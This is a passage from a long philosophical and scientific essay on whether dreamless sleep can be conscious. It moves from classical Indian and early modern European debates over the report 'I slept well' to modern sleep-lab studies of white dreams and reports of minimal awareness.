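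Prasad quotes a related argument by the modern philosopher K. C. Bhattacharya. We cannot infer an absence unless we can conceive of it, and Bhattacharya held that we could get the idea of an absence of knowledge only by being directly conscious of that absence while it lasted.

The circularity objection works only against part of what the sleeper says. "I knew nothing" can mean that the sleeper was unaware of the bedroom, and people can find that out without any memory of sleep. They see that the clock has moved on, or a friend says that she called and got no answer. We have also watched other people lie unresponsive for hours and get up refreshed. This ordinary observation gives us the link between rest and inactive senses that the Advaitins said we could never establish, and so it ends the regress.

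"I knew nothing" can also mean that there was no experience at all. The friend could not have seen that, and a blank memory does not prove it, so the Advaitins' criticism is right on this point. But it does not follow that the sleeper knows it by memory, because the sleeper may not know it at all. The argument shows at most that if sleepers know that they had no objects of experience, they know it by memory. A Nyāya philosopher can deny that sleepers know this and still hold that sleep is unconscious.

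Fainting is also a problem for Advaita, because someone who comes round from a faint says "I knew nothing" just as a sleeper does. If those words show that the sleeper was aware, they show the same of someone who fainted or was knocked out by a blow to the head. Prasad complains that Vedāntins have never adequately explained the loss of consciousness caused by fatigue, anaesthesia or alcohol. An Advaitin can consistently say that consciousness never lapses in any of these cases. But then people would say the same thing after any blackout, so the statement is no special evidence about sleep.

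### Who is the "I" that slept well?

Advaitins held that the ordinary sense of being "I" shuts down in deep sleep, so they had to explain how anyone could remember that *I* slept well. Their answer, which Thompson calls clever, is that there is ignorance during sleep but no ego to claim it. On waking, the ego starts up again and takes the lingering impression of not-knowing as its own, which produces the thought "I did not know anything."

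The eleventh-century theologian Ramanuja, in *Vedanta Sutras*, his commentary on a founding text of Vedānta, accepted that what people say on waking is about their past state of sleep, but he thought it showed the opposite of what Advaitins claimed. People say "I slept well", so he argued that the "I" must have been there to enjoy the sleep. Nobody reports having been pure consciousness without an ego. He also argued that "I was conscious of nothing" can't be used to prove awareness, because it denies awareness, and if "nothing" rules out everything, it rules out the Advaitins' pure consciousness too.

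He then had to explain "I was not conscious of myself", which people also say. He took this to deny only that the sleeper was aware of particulars such as their caste, their station in life and where they were sleeping.

Advaitins took the report of having slept well as evidence of a witness without an "I", while Ramanuja took it as evidence of an "I" that never goes away. Neither inference is reliable, because the speaker is awake when making the report and will say "I" whatever the night was like.

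Some Advaitins also doubted the argument from memory. Memory requires an impression that an experience leaves behind when it ends, but on the Advaita view ignorance continues from sleep into waking, so it is hard to see what has ended. Dasgupta reports that Sureśvara, an early Advaitin, rejected the memory account for this reason. The *Vivaraṇa*, an influential Advaita commentary, kept it by borrowing from Yoga. It holds that deep sleep has a passing state of its own, through which the sleeper is aware of ignorance, and which leaves an impression when it ends. This makes memory possible, but it also means that the sleeper was aware of something, so it is no longer clear that the experience was empty.

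### What Thompson takes the argument to establish

Thompson claims much less than the Advaitins did, since he does not think that consciousness lasts all night. Someone with a genuine memory of deep sleep might still have been unconscious for long stretches, recalling only the conscious parts and running them together. Thompson also accepts that people are often wrong about how they slept. He says his argument requires only that a true memory of dreamless sleep be possible. Psychologists usually define episodic memory as memory of particular events that the person experienced at the time. So if anyone could have a true episodic memory of being dreamlessly asleep, dreamless sleep can be conscious, and scientists should not define consciousness as what disappears in it.

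This works well against the definition but is weaker as a positive argument. A true episodic memory of dreamless sleep is possible only if one can have experiences during dreamless sleep. Nyāya philosophers denied that one can, so anyone who agrees with them will also deny that such a memory is possible.

Thompson also offers a version of the argument that does not depend on recollection. Edmund Husserl used the word "retention" for holding on to what has only just passed, such as the last note of a melody. Thompson suggests that a person who has just woken may hold on to sleep in this way, and that this explains why we seem to know from the inside that we were asleep. He quotes Proust's narrator, who wakes in the middle of the night unsure where or even who he is, with only a bare "sense of existence", and thinks this may be a taste of deep-sleep awareness. But it may equally be what the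 first second of being awake is like. Retention also covers only what has just passed, so at most it could be evidence about the end of the night.

Windt, in her commentary, finds the case for the possibility compelling but raises three objections that a defender of the default view might make:

- Researchers need a way to tell true reports of dreamless experience from false ones.
- Sleepers must also be able to report when there was *no* experience. Otherwise, nobody can say how often such experience occurs.
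- Expert meditators, who supply much of Thompson's evidence, may be too unusual a group to justify changing how scientists classify sleep.

Windt replies that dream researchers already face the first two problems and have a working policy for them. They trust reports collected under good conditions, above all immediately after waking, including reports of *not* having dreamt. Without trusting those negative reports, they could never have concluded that dreams are more common in REM sleep. Windt argues that the same policy should cover reports of dreamless experience. A defender of the default view who dismisses those reports on principle has to explain why dream reports deserve more trust.

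Windt strengthens the comparison with the case of Norman Malcolm, a philosopher who argued in the 1950s that nobody has experiences while sound asleep, and that people infer on waking that they dreamt. She restates his view as a five-step Nyāya inference and finds it circular in the same way. If someone dreamt of climbing a mountain last night, Malcolm could infer that the dream involved no real thoughts or feelings only if he already knew that dreaming is a state without them.

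As Windt recognises, researchers who follow her policy and trust a sleeper who reports bare awareness must also trust one who reports no experience at all. A modern Advaitin would then have to admit that sleepers of the second kind were unconscious. The policy also weakens the evidence that started the dispute, the remark "I slept well". Someone who says this over breakfast is judging a whole night, so the remark is much closer to the general opinions about one's dreams that Windt distrusts than to the prompt reports that dream researchers trust.

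Thompson welcomes these points in his reply, *Steps Toward a Neurophenomenology of Conscious Sleep*. He writes that he had argued that the default view is probably false, and that Windt has shown that it conflicts with the methods of sleep science. He concedes that meditators' practices may be too remote from ordinary sleep to justify a wholesale reclassification. He disagrees mainly about whether to call a bare sense of "now" selfless, since Advaitins and Husserl would both count it as a minimal form of self-experience. He also wonders whether some feeling of having a body would remain.

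### Other ways to explain the statement

The memory argument depends on its second premise, that sleepers know directly how they slept. Knowing this doesn't feel like reasoning, and Ramanuja denied that people who say they slept well mean "as now I feel pleasure, so I slept then also". But people often make inferences without noticing any steps, as when someone opens the door, sees a wet street and says "It rained".

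Feeling rested could lead someone to say "I slept well" in the same way. When people feel rested after a bad night or tired after a good one, their reports should follow how they slept if they are remembering, and how they feel if they are inferring. Thompson allows that someone could wake refreshed after a night that recordings show to have been restless. He also cites studies of people with insomnia, who often say they were awake when researchers wake them from what recordings show to be sleep. He leaves open how often people judge their sleep correctly.

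"I slept for a long time" is the part of a waking report that sounds most like a memory of something experienced. Windt suggested that a bare sense of duration during sleep might explain it, but a brain process that keeps time without any experience would explain it just as well. Like a stopwatch, the sleeping brain might track time without feeling it pass, using hours of bodily change to produce an estimate on waking, helped by daylight, hunger or a stiff neck.

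If so, the third premise fails for this kind of information, because the sleeper has retained something they never experienced. Thompson accepts that information may build up unconsciously in this way. He replies that *episodic* memory still requires experience. That is true by definition, but we then need some way to tell whether a particular "I slept well" is an episodic memory, and we can't tell from the sleeper's confidence.

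Thompson also mentions evidence that the brain strengthens and reorganises memories during deep sleep. This supports the Yoga view that some mental work continues then, whereas Advaita and Nyāya both held that the mind shuts down. But researchers think this work happens without consciousness, so mental activity during sleep does not show that the sleeper is conscious.

We also don't need consciousness to last through the night to explain why we wake up as the same people. Prasad describes how the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu explained this without a soul or conscious deep sleep, by saying that dispositions continue in a latent form and become active again on waking. Most people today would say something similar about the brain.

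Feeling rested and unconsciously keeping track of time are familiar and require no special kind of awareness, so anyone who offers "I slept well" as evidence of experience has to show that these do not fully explain the report. Advaitins have even more to prove, because they claim that consciousness lasts through every moment of dreamless sleep, which no memory could establish. A Nyāya philosopher who says that dreamless sleep is *never* conscious also makes a universal claim, and it depends on the Nyāya theory of cognition because blank memories cannot establish it. Thompson's claim that dreamless sleep may sometimes be conscious is the easiest to defend.

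### Descartes, Locke and Leibniz

European philosophers had a similar dispute in the seventeenth century, but they assumed that we remember nothing from deep sleep. René Descartes held that the mind's whole nature is to think, so it thinks for as long as it exists. When Pierre Gassendi asked him in 1641 about deep sleep and life in the womb, Descartes replied that we have thoughts then and forget them. He argued that remembering requires traces in the brain, and that the brain of an infant or a deep sleeper may be unfit to receive them.

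Descartes, like the Advaitins, made consciousness the essence of the self, so he too needed it to last all night. The Advaitins argued from what sleepers remember, but Descartes had to explain why sleepers remember nothing. His explanation protects his theory but also rules out any support for it from waking reports.

John Locke attacked the theory in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He argued that thinking is something the soul does, as moving is something the body does, and not its essence. This is close to the Nyāya position. Locke added that nobody can think, awake or asleep, without being aware of it. He compared saying that a man is always thinking but not always conscious of it to saying that he is always hungry but doesn't always feel it.

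Descartes could agree with that, since he held that we are aware of our thoughts as we have them and only forget them later. Locke found it hard to believe that a soul could be thinking at one moment and, in a man just woken, recall none of it the next, and he wanted more than a bare assertion to show it. He also asked what such thinking would be good for, and compared a mind that retains nothing to a mirror. Neither point is decisive, because useless thoughts may still occur, and how quickly sleepers forget is a question for experiments.

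Locke's best point is that whether he thought at all last night is a question of fact. His opponents answered it by assuming a hypothesis about the soul that was itself in dispute, and he said the same method could prove that watches think. This puts the burden of proof on Descartes, who claims that everyone thinks throughout every night. However, Locke goes too far in concluding that dreamless sleepers do not think, because a lack of proof that they do means only that we don't know.

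Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in about 1704 and published posthumously in 1765. He accepted that the claim needs an argument, and offered one that doesn't rely on memory. He argued that we have countless perceptions that are too faint or too familiar to notice, such as the sound of a mill we have lived beside for years. When we hear the roar of the sea, we must in some way perceive each wave, since a hundred thousand nothings can't add up to something. No noise could wake us, he thought, unless we had perceived its quieter beginning while still asleep. He also argued that Locke's view leads to an infinite regress, because if we had to notice every thought, we would have to notice the noticing too, and would never get on to a new thought.

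The argument from waking shows that a sleeper's ears and brain respond to sounds, which nobody now doubts, but not that the sleeper feels anything. Leibniz distinguished perception from apperception, the awareness of what one perceives, and his readers still disagree about whether perceptions without apperception feel like anything. If they don't, Locke can accept that sleepers have them and still say that the sleeper was unconscious. If they do, the sleeper had faint contents and overlooked them, but Leibniz has to show that the sleeping brain does more than register the noise.

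## When a woken sleeper reports nothing, was there no experience or no memory?

Descartes held that deep sleepers think and then forget their thoughts, and Locke wanted evidence of it. In the seventeenth century, they could only ask people in the morning. Researchers in a sleep laboratory can use recordings to wake a sleeper in a known stage and ask within seconds. Some time still passes between the experience and the answer, so Descartes could still say that the sleeper forgets the thoughts in that interval.

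### How dreaming became tied to REM sleep

*We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025), a review of 69 awakening studies, describes a 1937 experiment in which someone twisted a doorknob while a sleeper was in what we now call N3. The sleeper heard it and woke up saying that someone "had made a noise like a train". The experimenters thought the dream came from a minute of lighter sleep between the noise and the report.

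In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman described REM sleep. They questioned sleepers 27 times during periods of rapid eye movement and got 20 detailed dream reports. In a larger study a few years later, sleepers reported dreams after 80% of awakenings from REM sleep but only 7% from NREM sleep. Many researchers concluded that people dream in REM sleep and hardly at all outside it. They took denials of dreaming as seriously as reports of dreams, as Windt (2013) notes in *Reporting dream experience*.

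In the early 1960s the psychologist David Foulkes replaced the question "What were you dreaming?" with "What was going through your mind?" and got reports of experience from up to 70% of NREM awakenings, compared with the earlier 7%. Someone who had been worrying about an unpaid bill could truthfully answer "nothing" to the first question but not to the second.

Defenders of the old view replied that NREM dreams were leftover memories of REM dreams, or that people made them up as they woke. Mutz and Javadi (2017), in *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness*, reject the first explanation because people report dreams when woken before their first REM period of the night and after short naps without REM sleep. Neither finding rules out that people make up dreams as they wake, which remains a possible source of error in every dream report.

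Tore Nielsen's review of 35 studies from 1953 to 2000 found average recall rates of 82% for REM and 43% for NREM sleep, according to Stucky. The NREM figure rose to about 60% in the 1990s. People's sleep is unlikely to have changed that much in forty years, so many early reports of nothing probably depended on how researchers collected them.

### Waking people many times a night

Early studies rarely woke anyone more than six times a night. Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, woke seven healthy volunteers about 18 times a night. The volunteers had practised with the questionnaire at home for two weeks. In the laboratory, a computer played a short sound every 15 to 30 minutes, whatever sleep stage they were in, and an experimenter asked over an intercom, "What was the last thing going through your mind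 prior to the alarm sound?"

The team sorted the answers into three groups. Some volunteers described an experience. One, woken after six minutes of N3, said "I was eating bacon". Others said they had been experiencing something but could not remember what, which researchers call a white dream. The rest said there had been no experience. After either of the last two answers, the interview ended and the volunteer went back to sleep.

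Volunteers were questioned 741 times. They described content 45% of the time, reported a white dream (a sense of having dreamed without recalling any content) 33% of the time, and reported no experience 22% of the time. They could describe content after 82% of awakenings from REM sleep, 42% from N2 and 23% from N3.

In an earlier study, Valdas Noreika and colleagues woke people repeatedly in the first part of the night and also found many white dreams. Josipovic and Miskovic put the rate at close to 40% in what were then called stages 2 and 3.

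Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, pooled 20 datasets containing 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. They sorted 1,550 of these by sleep stage and type of report. Some of the original teams used structured interviews, others collected free descriptions, and a few only recorded whether the person recalled a dream. Wong and colleagues count a report as "no experience" if the person recalls nothing and has no sense that there was anything to recall. They note that such a report may reflect either unconsciousness or a failure of memory.

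*Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states in sleep*, a smaller serial-awakening study from 2026, also separated the three kinds of report. The table compares its results with the averages in Stucky's review, where about three-quarters of the studies asked what had been going through the sleeper's mind and about a fifth asked what the sleeper had dreamt. Each cell gives the percentages of awakenings with content, a white dream and no experience, in that order.

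| Source | N2 | N3 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siclari and colleagues | 42; other two together 58 | 23; other two together 77 | 82; other two together 18 |
| Wong and colleagues | 56, 8, 36 | 48, 11, 41 | 81, 2, 17 |
| *Multisensory integration* | 56, 22, 22 | 32, 18, 50 | 88, 12, 0 |
| Stucky (averages across studies) | 53, 22, 36 | 51, 29, 21 | 83, 7, 13 |

Stucky's rows don't add up to 100 because only 22 of the 69 studies recorded all three kinds of report.

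In all the sources, people woken from REM sleep can usually describe an experience, and people woken from N2 can do so about half the time. The results for N3 differ. In the pooled database and the 2026 study, reports of no experience are more common in N3 than in N2. In Stucky's averages they are less common, though the difference is not statistically significant. Wong and colleagues had only 64 awakenings from N3, compared with 861 from N2, so their N3 figures are rough.

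White dreams vary even more between studies, making up a third of the reports that Siclari and colleagues collected but only 6% of those in the pooled database. The sleepers probably did not differ that much. Siclari's volunteers had learned beforehand that "I was experiencing something but can't say what" was an acceptable answer, and people who have not been told this may say "nothing".

Researchers can also miscount white dreams as unconsciousness when they summarise results. Darracq, Funk and colleagues (2018), in *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, write that sleepers report unconsciousness after 58% of awakenings from N2 and 77% from N3. Those figures appear to be 100 minus the 42% and 23% in the 2013 study, which would mean that they include every white dream. The 2013 study had only 164 reports of no experience, which would be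 no more than about 30% of the awakenings from N2 and N3 even if all of them had come from those stages. Elsewhere in the same paper, Darracq and colleagues count white dreams as conscious.

### Do dream reports describe anything that happened during sleep?

All of these percentages rest on the assumption that people who report dreams had experiences while they slept. Malcolm, whose view Windt recast as a Nyāya inference, rejected this assumption in response to the early work on REM sleep. He argued that our only criterion for saying that someone dreamt is that the person wakes up and tells a dream. He thought that talking or thrashing about in bed would show only that the person was partly awake. To someone sound asleep, he wrote, "things cannot even seem". He concluded that scientists who used eye movements as a sign of dreaming had replaced the ordinary concept with a new one.

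If Malcolm is right, no sleeper has any experience, and the volunteer who describes eating bacon and the one who reports nothing begin to differ only on waking. But his argument depends on the view that the criteria we use to apply a word fix its meaning. Hilary Putnam and other critics rejected this view because we often have good indirect evidence for things that no single criterion settles. Windt adds that we cannot learn from how we use the word "experience" whether there is something it is like to be asleep and dreaming.

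In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett questioned the usual assumption that a dream is first experienced and then stored in memory. He suggested that the brain might compose dreams unconsciously, store them like recordings on a cassette and load them into memory on waking. The person would then remember a dream they had never experienced. Dennett wanted to show that the person reporting the dream could not tell whether this had happened, not that dreams actually work this way.

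Descartes proposed that people in deep sleep have experiences they don't remember. In his cassette theory, Dennett proposed the reverse, that dreamers remember experiences they never had. If both can happen, neither a dream report nor a report of nothing proves whether the sleeper had an experience.

Some evidence seems to count against the cassette theory. People who know they are dreaming can signal to researchers while still asleep by moving their eyes in a pattern agreed in advance. Patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who lack the usual paralysis of REM sleep, may fight or run in bed and then describe a dream of doing the same. A determined sceptic can reply that unconscious processes produced both the movements and the later memory, or that only these unusual dreams are conscious. Windt accepts that no experiment could refute this sceptic, who has ruled out reports as evidence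 in advance.

In his later book *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett went further and argued that over very short intervals there is no fact about whether someone had an experience and then forgot it, or never had it. He also held that part of what it is to be conscious is to have some effect on memory and later behaviour. On that view, a sleeper whose supposed experience left no effects at all did not have one, so there is no question of whether it was absent or forgotten.

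Dennett's view is simple, but it settles by definition what looks like a question of fact. If someone has a nightmare and every trace of it disappears before they wake, most people would say that the person suffered and doesn't remember it. Dennett can agree if the nightmare affected the sleeper in some way at the time, for example by making them cry out. He can't agree if it had no such effect, and many readers will find that hard to accept.

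### Can we trust a report of nothing?

Windt answers the sceptics with an inference to the best explanation. People wake up and describe vivid scenes, and Windt argues that no rival theory explains this as well as the view that they had those experiences during sleep. Under the cassette theory, dream memories would have to form in a special way that has no counterpart in waking life. The theory also does not easily explain why some brain-damaged patients stop dreaming without losing their memory, while some patients with amnesia still report images as they fall asleep.

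Windt defends only dream reports given promptly and under good conditions, and the history of opinions about colour in dreams shows why. From about 1930 to 1960, many people believed they dreamt mostly in black and white, a view that was less common before and after. The one study that counted colour words in individual dream reports from the 1940s found no difference from later decades. People seem to have been wrong about their dreams in general, though they described particular dreams much as people do now.

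She also trusts reports of not dreaming, which commits her to the further assumption that dreams can be reported, at least under ideal conditions. Without this assumption, she argues, scientists could not connect dreaming with any evidence.

Her argument is weaker for reports of nothing, however. When someone describes a giant vulture at the window, by far the best explanation is that they had an experience of one. When someone reports nothing, the absence of experience is a good explanation, but so is forgetting, since volunteers who describe a dream at night may have no memory of it in the morning. The assumption that dreams are reportable doesn't settle the question either, because it limits what researchers can study without limiting what sleepers can experience.

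There is some evidence that how people are woken affects whether they report an experience. In Stucky's review, people described one about 10 percentage points more often when researchers called their name than when they used an alarm or another sound, and the difference was concentrated in NREM sleep. Recall was also about 14 points higher at home than in the laboratory, and 9 points lower in studies that ran over several days. Stucky argues that how someone is woken can't change what they had already been dreaming, so many reports of nothing must come from forgetting.

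This is plausible, but the comparison is between different studies, and laboratories that call people by name may differ in other ways too. A gentle awakening might also give people more time to form images as they wake, which they could mistake for a dream. Randomly assigning the awakening method within the same sleepers and sleep stage would address the first problem but not the second.

The effect of tiredness is similarly ambiguous. On the first night of a run, two of Siclari's seven volunteers never said they had experienced nothing when woken from N2 or N3 sleep. On later nights, they said so after 30% of these awakenings. They may have been sleeping more deeply by then and had fewer experiences, or they may have been too groggy to remember them. After two awakenings from slow-wave sleep, the volunteer was too sleepy or confused to understand the questions and gave no usable answer.

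We can't tell from the reports alone whether a sleeper had no experience or forgot it. Let *e* be the share of awakenings at which the sleeper had just been having an experience, and let *r* be the share of those experiences that the sleeper remembers at least as a white dream. If nobody invents dreams on waking, the share of awakenings with some reported experience is *e* × *r*. In the pooled database, that share is 59% for N3. Sleepers may have been having experiences at 59% of awakenings and remembered all of them (*e* = 0.59, *r* = 1), or they may have been having experiences at every awakening and forgotten 41% of them (*e* = 1, *r* = 0.59). Any other values of *e* and *r* whose product is 0.59 fit equally well.

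Forgetting can only add to the reports of nothing, so the share of awakenings that followed a moment without experience cannot be larger than the share that produced such reports. In this sample, at most 41% of awakenings from N3 and 36% of those from N2 followed a moment without experience, and the true figures could be as low as zero.

### What is a white dream?

White dreams bear on this question because people who have them say they dreamed but cannot say what about. *Dreaming Characteristics in Non-Rapid Eye Movement Parasomnia* summarises three proposed explanations. The sleeper may have had an ordinary dream and forgotten its content. The dream may have had images too faint or unstable to describe. Or the experience may have had no content.

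*The individual determinants of morning dream recall* (Elce, Bergamo and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence for forgetting. Every morning for 15 days, 204 healthy Italian adults recorded what had been going through their minds just before they woke up, for a total of 2,900 reports. On average, 58% of a person's reports had content, 14% were white dreams and 28% were reports of no dream.

Elce and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a dream of either kind if they took an interest in dreams, if their minds wandered often, or if they tended to have long nights with little N3 sleep. Other traits predicted whether they could say what the dream was about. White dreams were more common among older people and those more vulnerable to interference. The team measured this vulnerability with the Stroop test, in which people have to name the colour of the ink while ignoring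 a word that spells out a different colour.

This fits the idea that we lose dreams when something distracts us on waking, such as an alarm, a bed partner or thoughts of the day's first meeting. Scores on tests of recalling a story or redrawing a complicated figure from memory did not predict white dreams. So people who forget their dreams don't seem to have poor memories in general, though these tests may miss whatever goes wrong with memory between sleep and waking.

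Elce and colleagues also found that reports of white dreams and of dreams with content both tended to follow longer, lighter sleep than reports of no dream. They conclude that white dreams are real dreams whose content has faded.

The evidence points that way but doesn't exclude the alternatives. The traits accounted for only about 11% of the variation between white dreams and dreams with content. Most participants wore only a movement monitor, so the team didn't know which sleep stage they woke from. Faint dreams might also be the easiest for a distraction to displace, in which case poor quality and forgetting would together produce white dreams.

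*Dream Generation and Recall in Daytime NREM Sleep of Patients With Narcolepsy* also suggests that sleepers can dream and forget the content. After short daytime NREM naps, patients with type 1 narcolepsy and a comparison group of sleepy people reported dreams of some kind about equally often (68% and 61%). But 43% of the patients' naps ended in a white dream, the sense of having dreamt without recalling any content, against 17% in the comparison group. If the two groups dreamt equally often, the patients forgot the content more often. However, the patients had only 28 NREM naps, and the result would be the same if they dreamt as often but less vividly.

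Peter Fazekas, Georgina Nemeth and Morten Overgaard argue that white dreams are degraded experiences. According to Josipovic and Miskovic, they think white dreams have content, but of a weak perceptual quality somewhere between a vivid dream and dreamless sleep. In support, they cite recordings in which brain activity before white dreams falls between the activity before remembered dreams and the activity before reports of no experience. This would explain why some people are sure they experienced something but can't say what, as can happen when someone awake glimpses a shape in fog.

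If people have forgotten the content of white dreams, waking them more gently or questioning them sooner should turn some of these dreams into full reports. These changes should make little difference if the content was never clear. But even if no amount of help recovers the content, the sleeper could still have forgotten it before waking up.

White dreams are weak evidence for experience without content. The term "contentless dreams", which writers sometimes use for them, may describe the report rather than the experience. People who have white dreams typically say that they were dreaming *something* but have forgotten what it was. Someone who had been aware of nothing in particular would have no content to forget, and might say instead that it was quiet or that they were simply there. A researcher with only three categories would have to fit that answer into one of them. Michalak and colleagues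 have since separated rich from simple white dreams and given minimal experience its own category.

### Could an experiment separate forgetting from absence?

In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, researchers woke six people from NREM sleep and said, "Tell me everything that was going through your mind before the alarm sound." When someone reported nothing or a white dream, the researchers asked whether the person was sure. The follow-up question catches hasty answers, but someone who has completely forgotten a dream can be just as sure there was none as someone who didn't dream.

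People report more when they are asked more specific questions. Windt describes a study in which people reported ten times as many emotions when they went through their dream reports line by line as when they described the dreams freely. Presumably many of the missing emotions had been in the dreams but hadn't seemed worth mentioning. But asking "Were you afraid?" can also suggest an emotion that wasn't there. The available answers also affect what people report. In another study Windt discusses, fewer people said that they had dreamt in black and white when they could say that they had forgotten the colour. Letting woken sleepers choose between "there was nothing" and "I don't remember" might likewise reduce reports of nothing, though the answer that seems right to them could still be wrong.

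In ordinary memory experiments, researchers know what a person saw, so they can give a relevant cue. Someone who has forgotten the word "apple" from a list may recall it on hearing "fruit". Researchers don't know what a sleeper dreamed, but they could try to influence the dream by playing sounds during sleep, as happened by chance with the doorknob in 1937. If a sleeper reported nothing, then heard the sound again and remembered a train, that would suggest a forgotten dream. But outside events often don't get into dreams. In the 2026 serial-awakening study, sounds, lights and touches had no significant effect on what sleepers reported seeing, hearing or feeling. If a cue fails to bring back a dream, that is therefore very weak evidence that there was no dream.

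Researchers could also vary the delay. If they questioned some sleepers immediately and others after one, two or five minutes, reports of nothing should become more common as people forgot. They could then estimate how many people would have remembered something with no delay. They could also test interference by giving some sleepers a distracting task as soon as they woke up. These experiments would measure how quickly people forget dreams after waking, and so how *r* in the arithmetic above falls. The starting value of *r* would stay unknown because the experiments would not show how much people had already forgotten when they woke.

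That starting value may be lowest in deep sleep (N3). Stucky discusses a theory that memories formed in one state are hard to reach from a very different one. N3 is less like wakefulness than N1 or REM sleep is, so on this theory people waking from it would forget more even if they had been having as many experiences. People would give the same reports if they had fewer experiences in N3, or if their experiences were fainter and left weaker memories.

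A sleeper's behaviour can sometimes provide evidence of experience that doesn't depend on memory. If someone shouts, ducks and holds up their hands at night but reports no dream in the morning, we can reasonably suspect that they had one and forgot it. In the parasomnia study, patients who sleepwalk or otherwise act while partly asleep in NREM sleep were more likely to recall no dream than patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder, even after recordings had captured an episode. But complicated movements might occur without any experience, and most sleepers lie still.

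Brain recordings can help, because the brain's activity during sleep doesn't depend on what the person remembers later. If a sleeper reports nothing but their recording resembles those from people who report dreams, they may have forgotten a dream. But researchers know which recordings go with experience only because they have matched them with reports. If people always forget some kinds of experience, the recordings of those experiences will always be in the "nothing" group, and researchers will come to treat them as signs of unconsciousness.

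People can certainly be conscious and not remember it. Patients under some sedatives, for example, talk and later remember nothing, but a nurse who heard them has evidence that they were conscious. If a sleeper's experience leaves no trace in memory or behaviour, the sleeper will give the same answer as one who had no experience, however quickly and carefully the researcher asks.

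## Do ordinary sleepers report awareness without content?

When a sleeper in Siclari's study reported no experience, the interview ended without anyone asking whether that meant complete oblivion or a quiet stretch in which the sleeper had somehow still been there. Michalak's team asked this question of healthy adults recruited through advertisements and word of mouth, so their results better reflect what ordinary sleepers say than reports from experienced meditators would.

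### A second question

Michalak and colleagues combined two experiments, recording 44 people, aged 26 on average, over 196 nights and waking them only from N2 sleep. In the first, the volunteers spent two hours before bed on a task or a set of standard activities. In the second, the researchers sometimes presented a light, sound or vibration during sleep, but they excluded those awakenings from this analysis. In both experiments, a short alarm sounded after at least five minutes of stable N2 sleep, and never within ten minutes of the end of a REM period. The researchers aimed for 8 to 12 awakenings a night.

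A recorded voice then asked a question that the team summarised as "What was going through your mind just before you woke up?" Across 1,024 awakenings, the volunteers described an experience 432 times, reported a white dream 364 times and reported no experience 228 times.

The researchers then asked people with a white dream whether they seemed to have forgotten something rich and detailed. They asked people who had reported nothing whether they had felt a sense of presence before waking, which they defined as a feeling of being alive, or of perceiving the present moment or the passage of time. They counted a yes to the question about presence as minimal awareness and a no as unconsciousness. On average, people said yes about half the time.

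Sleepers were labelled "unconscious" if they had nothing to describe, no impression of a lost dream and no sense of having been present, so nobody had to claim to remember being unconscious. The definition of presence covers several feelings. Both Windt's pure "now" and a vague feeling of being alive with no sense of time would qualify, so a yes to presence does not show which of the two the sleeper had.

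### How much unconsciousness is left?

If we split the 228 reports of nothing in half, about a tenth of all the awakenings remain as reported unconsciousness.

| What the sleeper reported | Number of awakenings | Share of all awakenings |
|---|---|---|
| An experience with content | 432 | 42% |
| A white dream | 364 | 36% |
| Nothing, but a sense of presence | about 114 | about 11% |
| Nothing, and no sense of presence | about 114 | about 11% |

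The last two rows are approximate because the "half" is an average over people, not over reports. Suppose one sleeper reports nothing ten times and denies any sense of presence in nine of those reports, while another reports nothing twice and never denies it. The average of their two rates is 45%, but nine of their twelve reports, or 75%, count as unconsciousness. If between a third and two-thirds of the 228 reports counted as unconsciousness, reported unconsciousness would make up 7% to 15% of the awakenings.

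The volunteers also differed a great deal: the average share of "unconscious" answers was 50%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Each person gave about five reports of nothing on average, and if everyone had answered by tossing a coin five times, the standard deviation would be about 22 points. Some people gave fewer than five reports, which would widen the spread, but probably not to 37 points. So some volunteers seem to have leaned towards answering "unconscious" and others away from it. They may have slept differently or understood "a sense of presence" differently. Stucky found that people's rates of reporting nothing from NREM sleep also vary more than chance would produce, even after allowing for age, sex and the study they took part in.

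The true share of people who did not feel present could be lower than a tenth, because some who said no may have felt present and forgotten it. It could be higher if some who said yes were mistaken.

### Do the two answers mean different things?

The volunteers' answers to the follow-up were related to other things they said, which would be unlikely if they had been guessing. At every awakening, they rated on five-point scales how deeply they had been sleeping and how sleepy they now felt.

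Participants rated their sleep shallowest after a sense of presence. Their depth ratings were a little over half a point higher after dreams, white dreams and reported unconsciousness, with little difference among the three. They felt sleepiest after reported unconsciousness, and about a third of a point less sleepy after dreams, white dreams or a sense of presence. Presence therefore differed from both dreaming and unconsciousness in rated sleep depth, but resembled dreaming in sleepiness.

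The split may also explain a surprising result. When the team first compared all 228 reports of nothing with the dream reports, people said they had slept more deeply when they had been dreaming, although dreamless sleep is supposed to be the deepest. The people who had felt present may have lowered the average depth for the reports of nothing.

Michalak and colleagues suggest that an absorbing dream makes sleep feel deep. People rated their sleep as deeper after vivid, bizarre and emotional dreams, and as shallower after thought-like experiences. They also rated it as deeper after white dreams that seemed to have been rich than after simple ones. Sleep generally felt shallower when brain activity was more wake-like, but less so when people had been dreaming. Over the night, sleep felt deeper and dreams became more immersive, even as slow-wave activity declined. If this is right, a sleeper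 with only a sense of presence would be neither absorbed in a dream nor unconscious, and might well feel barely asleep.

But the ratings are not independent evidence, because people gave them after answering the question about presence. Someone who has just agreed that they felt time passing may hesitate to call their sleep very deep. Conversely, people who felt they had been sleeping lightly might suppose that they must have been present. The sleepiness ratings have a different weakness, since we should trust the sleepiest people's memory least. Grogginess after waking could make someone forget a faint experience or just say no to a second question.

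The brain recordings don't show whether presence and unconsciousness are different states, because the team compared dream reports with all the reports of nothing together and did not compare reports of presence with reports of unconsciousness. The evidence for a difference is therefore what the same people said about depth and sleepiness moments later. I think the pattern is good evidence that the yes and no answers were not random, and weaker evidence that they were correct.

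### Could the sense of presence come from the question or the awakening?

Asking a sleepy person whether they felt alive, or in the present moment, may encourage them to say yes. The experimenters had also read the volunteers a manual explaining the questionnaire, had them practise it every morning at home for a week, and gone through it again before the experiment. Nobody had taught the volunteers to stay aware in sleep, but they already knew what kinds of answer the researchers were interested in.

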